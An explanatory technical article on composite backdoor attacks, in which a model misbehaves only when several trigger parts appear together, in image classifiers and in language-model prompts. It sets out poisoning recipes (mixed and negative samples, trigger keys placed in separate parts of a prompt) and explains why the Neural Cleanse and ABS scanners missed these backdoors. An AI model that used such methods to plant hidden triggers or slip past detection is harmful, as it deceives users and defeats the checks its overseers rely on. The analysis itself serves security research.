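# Composite backdoor attacks: triggers that work only in combination

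## What a composite backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. In a composite backdoor the trigger has several parts, each harmless on its own, and the hidden behaviour should appear only when all of them are present.

Two research groups have published attacks under the name "composite backdoor attack". *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes triggers built from things a classifier already recognises, such as two particular people in one photograph. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers made of ordinary words scattered across the separate parts of a language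 model's prompt. Many authors, including Lin and colleagues, use "trojan" as a synonym for "backdoor".

### The simple case: a patch on an image

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a backdoor into a small network that reads handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images, added a bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. That corner is always dark in the ordinary images, so normal use would not trigger the backdoor. They tested all ninety pairings of a true digit with a false one. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09 percent of the images with the pixel, and its error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

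The bright pixel is the trigger, the input pattern or condition that activates the backdoor. The target is the label the attacker wants the model to output. A poisoned sample is a training example that pairs the full trigger with the target. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the full trigger that produce the target.

The method also worked on road signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, a sign detector misclassified about 90 percent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a model without the backdoor. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. They also found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

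Someone has to put a backdoor into a model before its trigger will work, but the trigger then works on arbitrary inputs, as Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse*. This distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, which are small changes, each computed for one particular image, that fool a model nobody has tampered with.

In both composite attacks, the attacker is whoever trains the model. Gu and colleagues had already described this arrangement. A user sends a network design to an outside trainer, gets back the finished weights, and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on a private test set. The test set contains no triggers, so a backdoored model passes. Lin and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who knows the network fully and has access to its training data, for instance because the user has outsourced the training. Huang and colleagues assume an untrustworthy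 provider who offers a finished language model and fully controls the data and the training process. These assumptions give the attacker a lot of control. They fit cases where people download models from strangers, but they fit much less well when the attacker can only slip a few documents into a corpus that others collect.

### A trigger in parts

The table shows the behaviour the attacker wants from a trigger with two parts, A and B. The last column gives Lin and colleagues' face-recognition example.

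| Part A | Part B | Output | Example: who is in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | normal | someone else, recognised correctly |
| present | absent | normal | person A, recognised as A |
| absent | present | normal | person B, recognised as B |
| present | present | target | A and B together, recognised as C |

A composite backdoor's trigger condition is a logical AND. Lin and colleagues call what they implant an "XOR-like condition", which is a little confusing, since a strict exclusive-or would be true for either part alone and false for both together. With n parts, the truth table has 2ⁿ rows, and only the row where every part is present should give the target output.

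In a prompt, each part of the trigger is called a trigger key and is typically a single common word. Huang and colleagues also want the backdoor to activate only when each key is in its assigned part of the prompt. The false triggered rate is the share of inputs with an incomplete or misplaced trigger that still produce the target. A high attack success rate alone does not show that a backdoor is composite, because a model that responds to part A and ignores part B would score just as well on inputs that contain both.

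In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) tried to build a backdoor into models that answer questions about pictures. It was meant to activate only when the picture contained a patch and the question contained a particular word. When they trained only on examples with both, the network generally learned to respond to just one, usually the word. They made it require both by adding examples that had only the patch or only the word and kept the correct answer. Huang and colleagues use the same remedy and call such examples negative samples.

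One reason for an attacker to combine triggers is to avoid accidental activation, because a user who happens to type the trigger sees the model misbehave and may investigate. If a word appears by chance in one prompt in a thousand, and a second word does so independently at the same rate, both appear in one prompt in a million. Walmer and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both make arguments like this. The argument depends on the parts being more or less independent, though, and for some of the triggers that Lin and colleagues chose they are not. One of their object detectors reports a traffic light when shown a person holding an umbrella overhead. In COCO, the collection of annotated photographs they used for that model, the combinations they picked as triggers occurred naturally in about 0.7 percent of the training images on average. Someone using such a detector outdoors would presumably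 encounter the fault before long. Lin and colleagues combined features for a different reason, to evade tools that detect backdoors.

A composite backdoor needs its triggers in combination, unlike a multi-trigger backdoor, in which the attacker plants several triggers and any one of them is enough. Obidov and Guo (2026) make the same distinction in *LoRAScan*, a defence for language models. In the table, a multi-trigger backdoor would give the target in every row except the top one. Walmer and colleagues describe their own composite design as "one door with multiple keys". A defender can expose a multi-trigger backdoor by finding any one of its triggers, but finding one part of a composite trigger should produce nothing unusual.

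A trigger is not composite just because it covers a lot of the input. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes triggers that slightly alter a whole picture instead of covering a corner of it, and others that are Instagram-style colour filters. Each of these is a single pattern spread across the image. Nobody has trained the model to answer normally when it sees only half of the pattern, and half may well be enough to set off the backdoor. Compact patches behave this way too. Wang and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition model using a white square of 576 pixels as the trigger, then searched for the smallest pattern that would set it off. They found one less than a third of the square's size that still forced the target on more than 97.5 percent of images.

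### The two scanners the first attack set out to evade

Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that forces a model into one output, as evidence of a backdoor. A backdoor scanner is a tool that examines a finished model for backdoors before anyone uses it. Lin and colleagues designed their composite attack with two scanners in mind, Neural Cleanse and ABS, and reported that neither detected it.

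Neural Cleanse rests on the idea that a trigger is a shortcut. To turn an arbitrary picture into something an honest classifier calls a stop sign, one normally has to change a good deal of it. If a backdoor leads to that label, a small patch will do. So the scanner takes each label in turn, supposes that it might be the target, and looks for the smallest patch that sends all other images there. It describes a patch by a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which fixes for every pixel how strongly the pattern replaces the original image x. The altered image is

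$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

so a mask value of 1 overwrites the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. For a candidate label $y_t$ the scanner then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where f is the model, X is a set of clean images, and ℓ is the classification error measured against the candidate label. The first term is small when the patch succeeds in forcing the label. The second term, the sum of the mask values, is small when the patch is small. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99 percent of the images.

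Repeating this for every label gives a list of patch sizes, and the last step is to ask whether one of them is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of a label is

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{\big|\,\text{size} - \text{median size}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

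where the constant puts the index on the scale of a normal distribution. The scanner flags any label that lies on the small side with an index above 2. To take invented numbers, if the median size is 100, the MAD is 10 and one label needs a patch of only 40, its index is about 4 and the scanner flags it.

Wang and colleagues tested this on six backdoored models, all with patch-like triggers. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions of the same models scored below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the scanner wrongly flagged 23 labels along with the true target. Scanning is also slow when there are many labels, since each needs its own search. The full scan of that model took 5.2 hours, and a faster version took 1.3.

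Neural Cleanse relies on a trigger being much smaller than the natural features that can also force a label. Lin and colleagues give the example of deer antlers, which will make a classifier with no backdoor answer "deer" when someone pastes them onto another picture. Liu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on one common image classifier. It caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4 percent of the image, 40 percent of those with triggers covering 6 percent, and none with larger triggers. They were promoting a rival scanner, but one would expect Neural Cleanse to do worse as triggers grow. A trigger that consists of two whole faces is about as large as the natural features around it.

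The rival scanner, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), is named after the laboratory technique of applying a current to a spot in the brain and watching what the subject does. ABS similarly sets a single neuron's activation to a range of values, including very high ones, while keeping the input fixed, and records how the output changes. A neuron is suspicious if it raises the score of one particular label regardless of the input. This makes sense because Gu and colleagues found that some neurons in their road-sign detector responded only to the sticker.

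A clean network may also have a neuron that represents a strong feature of a class, so a suspect neuron does not prove that there is a backdoor. In its second step, ABS therefore tries to construct an input pattern or simple image filter that activates the suspect neuron, then applies it to clean images. If this consistently makes the network classify images of other classes as the suspected target, ABS reports a backdoor. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. It detected over 90 percent of the backdoors in most settings and needed only one example image per label.

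ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron, rather than a group of neurons acting together, is enough to raise the target. It also assumes that each target has one trigger, which works on any input. Its makers stated these assumptions and wrote that attacks requiring "various combinations of multiple triggers" were beyond the scope of ABS. Two of them, Yingqi Liu and Xiangyu Zhang, co-wrote the composite attack a year later. Because the 2020 attack exploited a limitation they had already stated, its success against ABS is unsurprising. The result against Neural Cleanse is somewhat more informative, although the size assumption there was also evident.

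### Two works, one name

The attacks of 2020 and 2024 are both called composite backdoors, and both work only when every part of the trigger is present, but they apparently have little else in common. Huang and colleagues do not cite the paper by Lin and colleagues. The 2020 attack makes a classifier give a wrong label when it meets a combination of familiar things, while the 2024 attack makes a language model produce a chosen label or sentence when certain words appear in certain parts of the prompt. A finding about one attack can't be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

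Huang and colleagues acknowledge two predecessors. One, published by Wenkai Yang and colleagues in 2021, inserts several trigger words at random positions in a sentence and activates the backdoor only if all of them appear. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), its training includes negative samples that contain all but one of the trigger words. The other, Walmer and colleagues' dual-key backdoor, splits the trigger between a picture and a question. Huang and colleagues' contribution is to spread the keys across the components of a language model's prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to.

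Two unrelated attacks are called CBA. Huang and colleagues use the name for theirs, and *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) uses it for a method that hides a backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on file that specialises a language model. The method merges a poisoned adapter with a clean one, and its trigger need not have multiple parts. Both papers also report a false trigger rate, abbreviated FTR. Work based on the BackdoorLLM benchmark, a standard set of backdoored language models, avoids the clash. Obidov and Guo, who test their defence on it, use CTBA (Composite Trigger Backdoor Attack) for the 2024 design and MTBA for the design in which any one of several triggers is enough.

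## Triggers made from features the model already recognises

Lin and colleagues backdoored a face-recognition model that identifies 1,283 people. The model recognises persons A and B separately, but usually answers with person C when both are in view. The backdoor responds to the two people rather than to a fixed pattern of pixels, so the attacker doesn't need particular photographs of them. If such a model controlled a door, A and B could stand in front of the camera together and get in as C.

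### Reassigning the space between two classes

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, converts the logits into probabilities and outputs the most probable class. Lin and colleagues started from the observation that when an image contains objects of two classes, both classes get a large logit, even though the model outputs only one. A network trained on single faces therefore already detects both A and B when they appear together, so the attacker only needs to change its output in that case.

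They illustrate this with a map on which the network places similar images close together. Pictures of A lie in one region, pictures of B in another, and pictures of both in between. In a clean model, the border between A and B runs through this middle region, so the model labels an image there either A or B. Backdoor training makes the model label images in that region C. When the trigger is a sticker, the network has to learn a new feature and link it to the target so strongly that it outweighs everything else in the image. Neural Cleanse and ABS look for that unusually strong link, which a composite trigger is supposed not to need.

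One way to check whether the necessary features already exist is to freeze the early layers of a network, which extract the features, and retrain only the last ones. In the face model, Lin and colleagues retrained only the last three of sixteen layers, and the attack still succeeded on 86.3 percent of images. The attack was less successful in a small network with seven trainable layers that sorts tiny images into ten classes. Retraining only the last layer gave a success rate of 22.5 percent, retraining the last three gave 62.8 percent, and retraining the last five gave 77.0 percent. So the features were partly in place, but retraining the final layer alone was far from enough.

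They also attacked face verification, where a model turns each face into a list of 1,024 numbers and judges two pictures to show the same person if their lists are close. They trained the model to place pictures containing both A and B near C, and it learned to do so. It also moved A and B far apart, apparently without being trained directly to do that. On a separate collection of people, the model correctly judged 88.6 percent of ordinary pairs, and the attack succeeded 80.1 percent of the time.

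### Normal, mixed and poisoned samples

To make training examples that contain both A and B, Lin and colleagues use a procedure they call a mixer, which combines two inputs into one. For tiny pictures, the mixer joins half of one image to half of another. For faces, it cuts out one face and pastes it into the other picture without covering too much of the face already in it. For news text, it replaces the second half of one passage with the second half of another. The attacker needs the mixer only for training, because afterwards any natural picture of A and B together should trigger the backdoor.

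The training set has three parts. If $x_K$ and $x'_K$ are two inputs of the same class K, the samples are

$$\text{normal: } (x_K,\; K) \qquad \text{mixed: } (\text{mixer}(x_K, x'_K),\; K) \qquad \text{poisoned: } (\text{mixer}(x_A, x_B),\; C)$$

where the second entry is the label. The normal samples teach the model its ordinary task, including that A alone is A. The poisoned samples teach it that A with B is C.

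The mixer leaves a seam where it joins two images, a line along which the pixel values jump. If only the poisoned samples had seams, the easiest way for the network to predict C would be by detecting a seam and ignoring the faces. To counter this, the attacker adds mixed samples, which join two images from the same class and carry the correct label. Because the attacker makes them for every class, a seam doesn't indicate any particular label.

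Lin and colleagues replace half of the normal samples with mixed ones. The number of poisoned samples depends on the number of classes. For the face model, they used about 300,000 normal samples, 300,000 mixed samples and 467 poisoned ones, or 0.08 percent. A model that sorts news into four topics needed 12,000 poisoned samples, about 9 percent of its training data. The mixer makes new combinations for each pass through the data so that the model doesn't just memorise a few of them. For inputs labelled A, B or C, the training objective has an extra term that pulls together the network's internal representations of inputs with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels.

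Variety in the training images seems to matter a great deal. The researchers first tried to do without the original training data by generating artificial images from the model itself and mixing those. The attack then worked poorly and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell, which they attribute to the generated images containing too few different combinations of features.

### A backdoor that looks composite and is not

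Lin and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, to test what each kind of sample contributes. The trigger was an airplane together with an automobile, and the target was "bird". The two ABS columns give the share of clean images that the scanner could cause to be classified under a single label by applying a pattern or an image filter it had reconstructed. Backdoors triggered by a patch often score above 0.9.

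| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate | ABS score, pattern | ABS score, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal only (clean model) | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| normal, mixed and poisoned | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| normal and poisoned | 81.2% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| mixed and poisoned | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | 1.0 |

Leaving out the mixed samples raised the attack success rate from 80.8 to 98.4 percent, but the model had learned to associate "bird" with the seam where the mixer joined the two halves, rather than with the combination of an airplane and an automobile. The trigger that ABS reconstructed from the model was a straight line in the position of the seam, and its score of 1.0 means that it worked on every clean image ABS tried. The attack succeeded on the test images because they came from the same mixer and had the same seam. The model would probably have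 classified half a frog joined to half a truck as "bird" too.

This backdoor has a one-part trigger but scores nearly perfectly on a test meant for two parts. The attacker wanted a composite trigger and built every poisoned sample from both classes, and would have had to run a scanner or try other combinations to find any reason for suspicion. The full design has a lower success rate, 80.8 percent, but that result is better evidence that the model uses the objects.

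ABS also detected the model trained without normal samples. Lin and colleagues believe that removing the normal images changed the distribution of the training data, and that ABS detected the seams as a kind of image filter. They did not test this explanation separately.

Mixed samples prevent the model from using the seam as a shortcut, but another shortcut remains. Both halves of a mixed sample come from the same class, and only the poisoned samples combine two different classes. A model could therefore fit all the training data with the rule "any two different classes in one image means bird". There is some evidence against this, because when the researchers mixed images of random classes to test a possible defence, airplanes and automobiles stood out as the classes that led to "bird". However, they give no false triggered rate, so we can't tell how often other pairs, such as an airplane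 next to a ship, set off the backdoor.

Accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence that the backdoor needs the full combination. It is more useful on CIFAR-10, where airplanes and automobiles make up a fifth of the test images. If the model took many of them for birds when they appeared alone, its accuracy would drop by more than the 0.3 points observed. But A and B are only two of the 1,283 people in the face model. Assuming everyone has about the same number of pictures, the model could get half the pictures of A and B wrong and lose less than 0.1 points of accuracy. Neither test set was built to show A together with someone other than B.

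Some later attacks include incomplete triggers in training or testing. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) attacks models that control robots, using a trigger that combines a starting pose with a faint image pattern. About 42 percent of the frames in its poisoned episodes contain only the pose or part of the image pattern, and these frames keep the robot's correct action. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a trigger based on the meaning of a sentence and tests it with the subject, action or object missing.

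### Results on seven tasks

Lin and colleagues backdoored four classifiers and three object detectors, which find the objects in a picture and draw a box around each. They used a different performance measure for the detectors, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. A detection counts as right only if its label is correct and the area its box shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

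| Task | Clean model, ordinary inputs | Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | Backdoored model, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
| Road signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Object detection, COCO | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.721 |
| Object detection, VOC | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
| Object detection, ILSVRC | 0.646 | 0.632 | 0.536 |

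The backdoor lowered scores on ordinary inputs by at most 1.4 points, in the ILSVRC detector, and by at most 1.2 points among the classifiers. The paper's headline success rate of 76.5 percent is the average of the last column, with the detection scores treated as percentages. The four classifiers alone average about 85.5 percent. The headline figure mixes two quantities, because a mean average precision of 0.54 does not mean that the attack works on 54 percent of pictures. It makes more sense to compare a detection score with the same detector's score on ordinary objects. By that comparison the COCO backdoor is strong, since the detector finds the false object more reliably than real ones.

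These figures are for inputs that contain little besides the trigger. When the faces of A and B were added to the background of someone else's portrait, the model output C in 81.7 percent of cases. Inserting the two trigger topics, world news and sport, into an article about another topic produced the target "business" in 84.1 percent. Adding more people to the trigger made little difference, with a success rate of 85.0 percent for three faces and 83.6 percent for four.

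The classifiers' test inputs in the table came from the same kind of mixer as their training data. To check whether the face backdoor depended on the mixer, Lin and colleagues composed pictures by hand in Photoshop. The attack worked on 8 of 9 pictures that showed only A and B, and on 7 of 9 that included another person. This suggests that the backdoor does not need the mixer, but 8 successes in nine pictures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to almost 100 percent. Lin and colleagues also wrote a few news passages that changed subject naturally, using phrases such as "by the way", and these triggered the backdoor in the topic model too.

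Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result when they independently reconstructed the attack for *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*. They followed the same steps on handwritten digits, with a 0 and a 1 together as the trigger and 2 as the target. The attack succeeded 95.4 percent of the time, but accuracy on ordinary digits was only 86.1 percent, compared with 99.1 percent for a model with their own kind of backdoor. They were presenting a competing attack and may not have tuned this one carefully. Even so, the method does not seem to guarantee the small loss of accuracy found in the original experiments.

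### Position as part of the trigger

Object detectors allow a more specific trigger, because the training data record where each object is. In the COCO detector, a person and an umbrella trigger a false traffic light only if the person is holding the umbrella overhead. Lin and colleagues translate "holding overhead" into four conditions on the boxes:

- The centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box.
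- The centre of the person lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella.
- The two boxes overlap by more than 0.07.
- The person's box has between 0.6 and 2.4 times the area of the umbrella's, so that both are at a similar distance from the camera.

The detector scored 0.769 on images that met these conditions. For other combinations, it detected a person walking a dog as a stop sign (0.75) and a keyboard with a mouse as a toaster (0.521).

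The attack on a COCO object detector doesn't need a mixer, because COCO already contains photographs of people under umbrellas that the attacker can use as poisoned samples. These photographs have no seams, so the attack doesn't need mixed samples either. The rest of the collection probably helps too. Its correctly labelled images of people without umbrellas, and of umbrellas that nobody is holding overhead, teach the detector not to change its output when it sees only one part of the trigger or both parts in the wrong position. Ordinary data provides nothing comparable for classifiers trained on one object per image.

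In 2020 the evidence that position mattered was thin, mostly example pictures such as one in which the detector behaved normally around people with a lowered umbrella. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of position with their own version of the umbrella trigger. They changed only the labels in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training images, then filmed people whose umbrellas moved in and out of position. When the umbrella was overhead, the detector labelled the person as a stop sign or failed to detect them in 95 to 98 percent of frames on average. When it was not, this happened in 0.5 to 3.9 percent. The highest rate without the umbrella overhead was 11 percent, in one video for one detector, and the errors they examined there occurred when the umbrella was very close to meeting the trigger's conditions.

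Their videos of moving umbrellas featured only two people and two umbrellas, and their training procedure differs from the 2020 one. But the backdoor mostly passed a demanding test, in which the frames contained both objects and only the arrangement was wrong.

### Why the two scanners missed it

Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small patch can force on all other images. Suppose it tests the label for person C in the backdoored face model. To make the model label someone else as C through the backdoor, a patch has to contain recognisable features of both A and B. A patch showing C's own features would also work, and needn't be any larger. C therefore requires a patch of about the same size as every other label does, so Neural Cleanse doesn't flag it.

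The measurements fit this explanation. Lin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times per model and averaged the anomaly index, for which a value above 2 indicates a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the clean model scored 1.37 and the backdoored model 1.26. On road signs, the clean model scored 1.57 and the backdoored model 1.60. They also tracked the size of the smallest patch during the search. It soon became very small for a model with an ordinary patch trigger, but for the composite backdoor it stayed close to that of a clean model.

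The face model, the clearest illustration of the idea, has no score because the scan had not finished after four days. Wang and colleagues had scanned a face model with the same number of labels in 5.2 hours, so the delay probably has more to do with the size of the network than with the backdoor.

ABS was tested only on CIFAR-10, because the available version ran on nothing else. It gave the backdoored model a score of 0.22 and the clean one 0.24. ABS looks for a single neuron that can raise the target label's output by itself. When the researchers compared activations with and without the trigger, a patch caused a large jump somewhere in the network, but the composite trigger caused no obvious one. Neither scanner was tried on the news model or the object detectors.

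*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) let ABS search for larger patterns, of up to 600 pixels, which is more than half of a CIFAR-10 image. ABS then flagged all five models with composite backdoors, but also all twenty clean models. With a limit that large, ABS can nearly always find a pattern that resembles the target class, such as the features of a dog for the label "dog". Distinguishing these natural patterns from implanted ones requires a further step, which later detectors add.

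Triggers that are not composite can also get past Neural Cleanse, however. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and models with that backdoor scored 0.96 and 1.12, lower than the composite ones. The low scores of the 2020 models are therefore evidence that their triggers are not small patches, but they are not evidence that the backdoors need both parts.

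## Triggers scattered over the parts of a prompt

Software that uses a language model often builds each prompt from several parts. Huang and colleagues used a common template with an instruction that describes the task and an input that supplies the text. The attack puts one trigger key in each part. In the emotion experiments, the instruction asked for the sentiment of a short message, and the input was the message. The instruction key was "instantly", the input key was "frankly", and the target was the label "joy". Each key could appear anywhere in its part.

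They also attacked a detector of hateful tweets, with "Normal" as the target output, and models that follow general instructions. The target for these models was an answer ending with a sentence that invites the reader to click on a malicious link. Scattering the keys changes each part of the prompt less than putting both in the same part would, which may help the attack get past filters that inspect the parts separately.

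### The training objective

Suppose a prompt p has n parts and its normal answer is s. Adding every key to its proper part gives $p_+$, which the attacker pairs with an altered answer $s_+$ that contains the target. Adding only some of the keys gives $p_-$, which keeps the normal answer s. Training then looks for the model weights w that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(p,\,s)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\,\ell\big(M_w(p),\,s\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(p_+,\,s_+)\in D_+}\,\ell\big(M_w(p_+),\,s_+\big)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{(p_-,\,s)\in D_-}\,\ell\big(M_w(p_-),\,s\big)$$

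where $M_w(p)$ is the model's output, ℓ is a loss that is small when the output matches the desired answer, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one set of training examples. The average over the clean data keeps the model accurate on ordinary prompts. The average over the poisoned samples, $D_+$, teaches it to produce the target, and the average over the negative samples, $D_-$, teaches it to ignore an incomplete trigger.

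If each key is either in its proper part or absent, one of the 2ⁿ combinations is the full trigger and one has no keys at all, so the number of incomplete triggers is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n}{k} = 2^n - 2$$

For n = 2, there are two incomplete combinations of keys: the instruction key alone and the input key alone. For n = 3, there are six: three single keys and three pairs.

The count of 2ⁿ − 2 is too small for text, because a word can appear in any part of the prompt. Each of the n keys can be absent or in any of the n parts, so there are (n + 1)ⁿ arrangements if no key appears twice. All of these are incomplete or misplaced triggers except the prompt with no keys and the prompt with every key in its correct part. That leaves 7 for two parts and 62 for three. The formula 2ⁿ − 2 includes only 2 and 6 of these, respectively.

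### What the model learns without negative samples

Huang and colleagues tested which negative samples were necessary by training versions of the backdoor that left some or all of them out. They used LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and 16,000 messages, each labelled with one of six emotions. The number of poisoned samples was 10 percent of the number of original training examples. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which each model produced the target. The first row is the attack success rate and the other rows are false triggered rates.

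| Where the keys are | Poisoned samples only | With single-key negatives | With the full negative set | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in their proper parts | 100.00 | 99.97 | 99.93 | 16.50 |
| "instantly" in the instruction, no "frankly" | 1.86 | 2.37 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| "frankly" in the input, no "instantly" | 99.96 | 2.61 | 1.66 | 2.41 |
| Both in the instruction | 95.22 | 44.25 | 1.42 | 2.97 |
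| Both in the input | 100.00 | 22.62 | 1.74 | 2.81 |
| Swapped, each in the other's part | 93.95 | 3.01 | 1.23 | 2.49 |
| "frankly" in the instruction, no "instantly" | 93.83 | 3.04 | 1.42 | 2.33 |
| "instantly" in the input, no "frankly" | 2.06 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 2.17 |

The model trained with poisoned samples only had learned to respond to "frankly" alone. It produced the target in at least 93 percent of cases when that word was present, in either part of the prompt, and "instantly" made no visible difference. Every poisoned sample contained both words, so the training data fitted three rules equally well: respond to "instantly", respond to "frankly", or respond to the pair. Responding to one word is the same kind of shortcut as the seam that Lin and colleagues' image model learned.

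Which word a model responds to seems to vary. When trained with few poisoned samples, GPT-J, another language model of similar size, tended to respond to the instruction key alone, even though its training included negative samples.

Adding negative samples with one key in its proper part removed the single-word shortcut. But the model still produced the target 44.25 percent of the time when both keys were in the instruction, and 22.62 percent when both were in the input. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to where the keys are. That can't be the whole explanation, because swapping the keys almost completely disabled the backdoor. The model may have learned the order of the words, "instantly" somewhere before "frankly", though the researchers did not test this. Two keys placed at random in the same part would be in that order about half the time, and swapped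 keys never would be.

They then added three more sets of negative samples: one with both keys in the instruction, one with both in the input, and one with the two swapped. This brought every false triggered rate below 2 percent. The last two rows of the table describe arrangements that were in none of the negative sets, so memorising the training examples does not fully explain the low rates there. However, those rates were already low with only single-key negatives.

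### How strong the main result is

The result in Huang and colleagues' abstract comes from the same model and messages, but with 3 percent of the samples poisoned instead of 10 percent. The attack succeeded every time, and the highest false triggered rate was 2.06 percent. The clean model gives the target label in 2.17 to 2.97 percent of the same cases because it sometimes mistakes another emotion for joy. So there is no sign that incomplete triggers activated the backdoor.

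The success rate needs a similar correction. The clean model answers "joy" for 16.5 percent of prompts with the full trigger, presumably because the test includes messages that are joyful. This hardly matters when the attack always succeeds, but with 1 percent poisoned samples the reported success rate was 28.1 percent, only about 12 points above the clean model's rate.

The attacker also has to add more data than the 3 percent figure suggests. Each of the five negative sets is as large as the poisoned set, so the altered samples amount to 6 × 3 = 18 percent of the original data. For 16,000 messages, that is 480 poisoned samples and 2,400 negative ones. At the 10 percent setting, the total rises to 60 percent of the original data. Only an attacker who controls the training, as Huang and colleagues assume, could easily add that much. Using fewer negative samples can increase false triggering.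 When the researchers halved each negative set for GPT-J but kept 3 percent poisoned samples, the false triggered rate for the instruction key alone rose from about 3 to 35 percent.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment they trained a small classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called them 7 only 9.8 percent of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5 percent. In a language model trained to answer in German when the prompt contained a certain name, clean examples raised the rate of this behaviour from 0 to 72 percent.

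The paper explains this with a simple regression model. If a trigger and a task always occur together in the poisoned data, nothing in that data separates their effects, and the usual preference for small weights favours attributing the behaviour to the task. In the digit experiment, the classifier could learn the false labels from the shapes of the digits, without using the patch. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger as the explanation.

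Two trigger keys that always appear together create the same ambiguity, and negative samples resolve it by showing each key without the target. But each backdoor that Clarke and colleagues studied has a single trigger, and their clean examples contain no part of it, so the parallel with composite triggers is untested. The parallel still suggests that a defender should not judge poisoned samples in isolation, since their effect depends on the rest of the training set.

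### Larger models, and pictures

With 10 percent of samples poisoned, the attack worked almost every time on all five language models that Huang and colleagues tried, and false triggered rates were close to zero. They also compared three sizes of LLaMA on the emotion messages. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate, then the highest of the seven false triggered rates.

| Poisoned samples | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
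|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.1% / 16.7% | 70.0% / 24.4% | 50.8% / 39.4% |
| 3% | 100.0% / 2.1% | 89.9% / 3.6% | 96.5% / 2.9% |
| 5% | 98.3% / 0.7% | 100.0% / 1.5% | 50.3% / 0.9% |
| 10% | 99.9% / 1.7% | 98.2% / 2.7% | 100.0% / 1.2% |
| 15% | 100.0% / 2.1% | 99.7% / 2.5% | 99.8% / 1.0% |

They conclude that larger models need more poisoned samples, because the attack became reliable at 3 percent for the smallest model, 5 percent for the middle one and 10 percent for the largest. The evidence for this is weak. At 1 percent the smallest model was the hardest to attack, and at 3 percent the largest was easier to attack than the middle one. When the poisoned samples increased from 3 to 5 percent, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 50.3 percent for the largest model, and it also fell for two other models, GPT-J and BLOOM-7B.

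Huang and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes learns too much from the negative samples and stops responding to the keys even when the trigger is complete. The largest model's false triggered rates fell at the same point, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers appear to have trained one model per setting and repeated only the evaluation, so some of the irregularity may be chance. Determining whether model size matters would take several training runs per setting.

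Like Walmer and colleagues, they also split the trigger between a picture and a question, using a red patch and the word "perhaps". Two kinds of negative sample are enough here, because a word cannot appear in the picture or a patch in the question. With 10 percent poisoned samples, success rates were above 92 percent and false triggered rates below 10 percent. Most false activations came from the word. The patch alone almost never produced the target, but with few poisoned samples the word alone sometimes produced it in more than 60 percent of cases.

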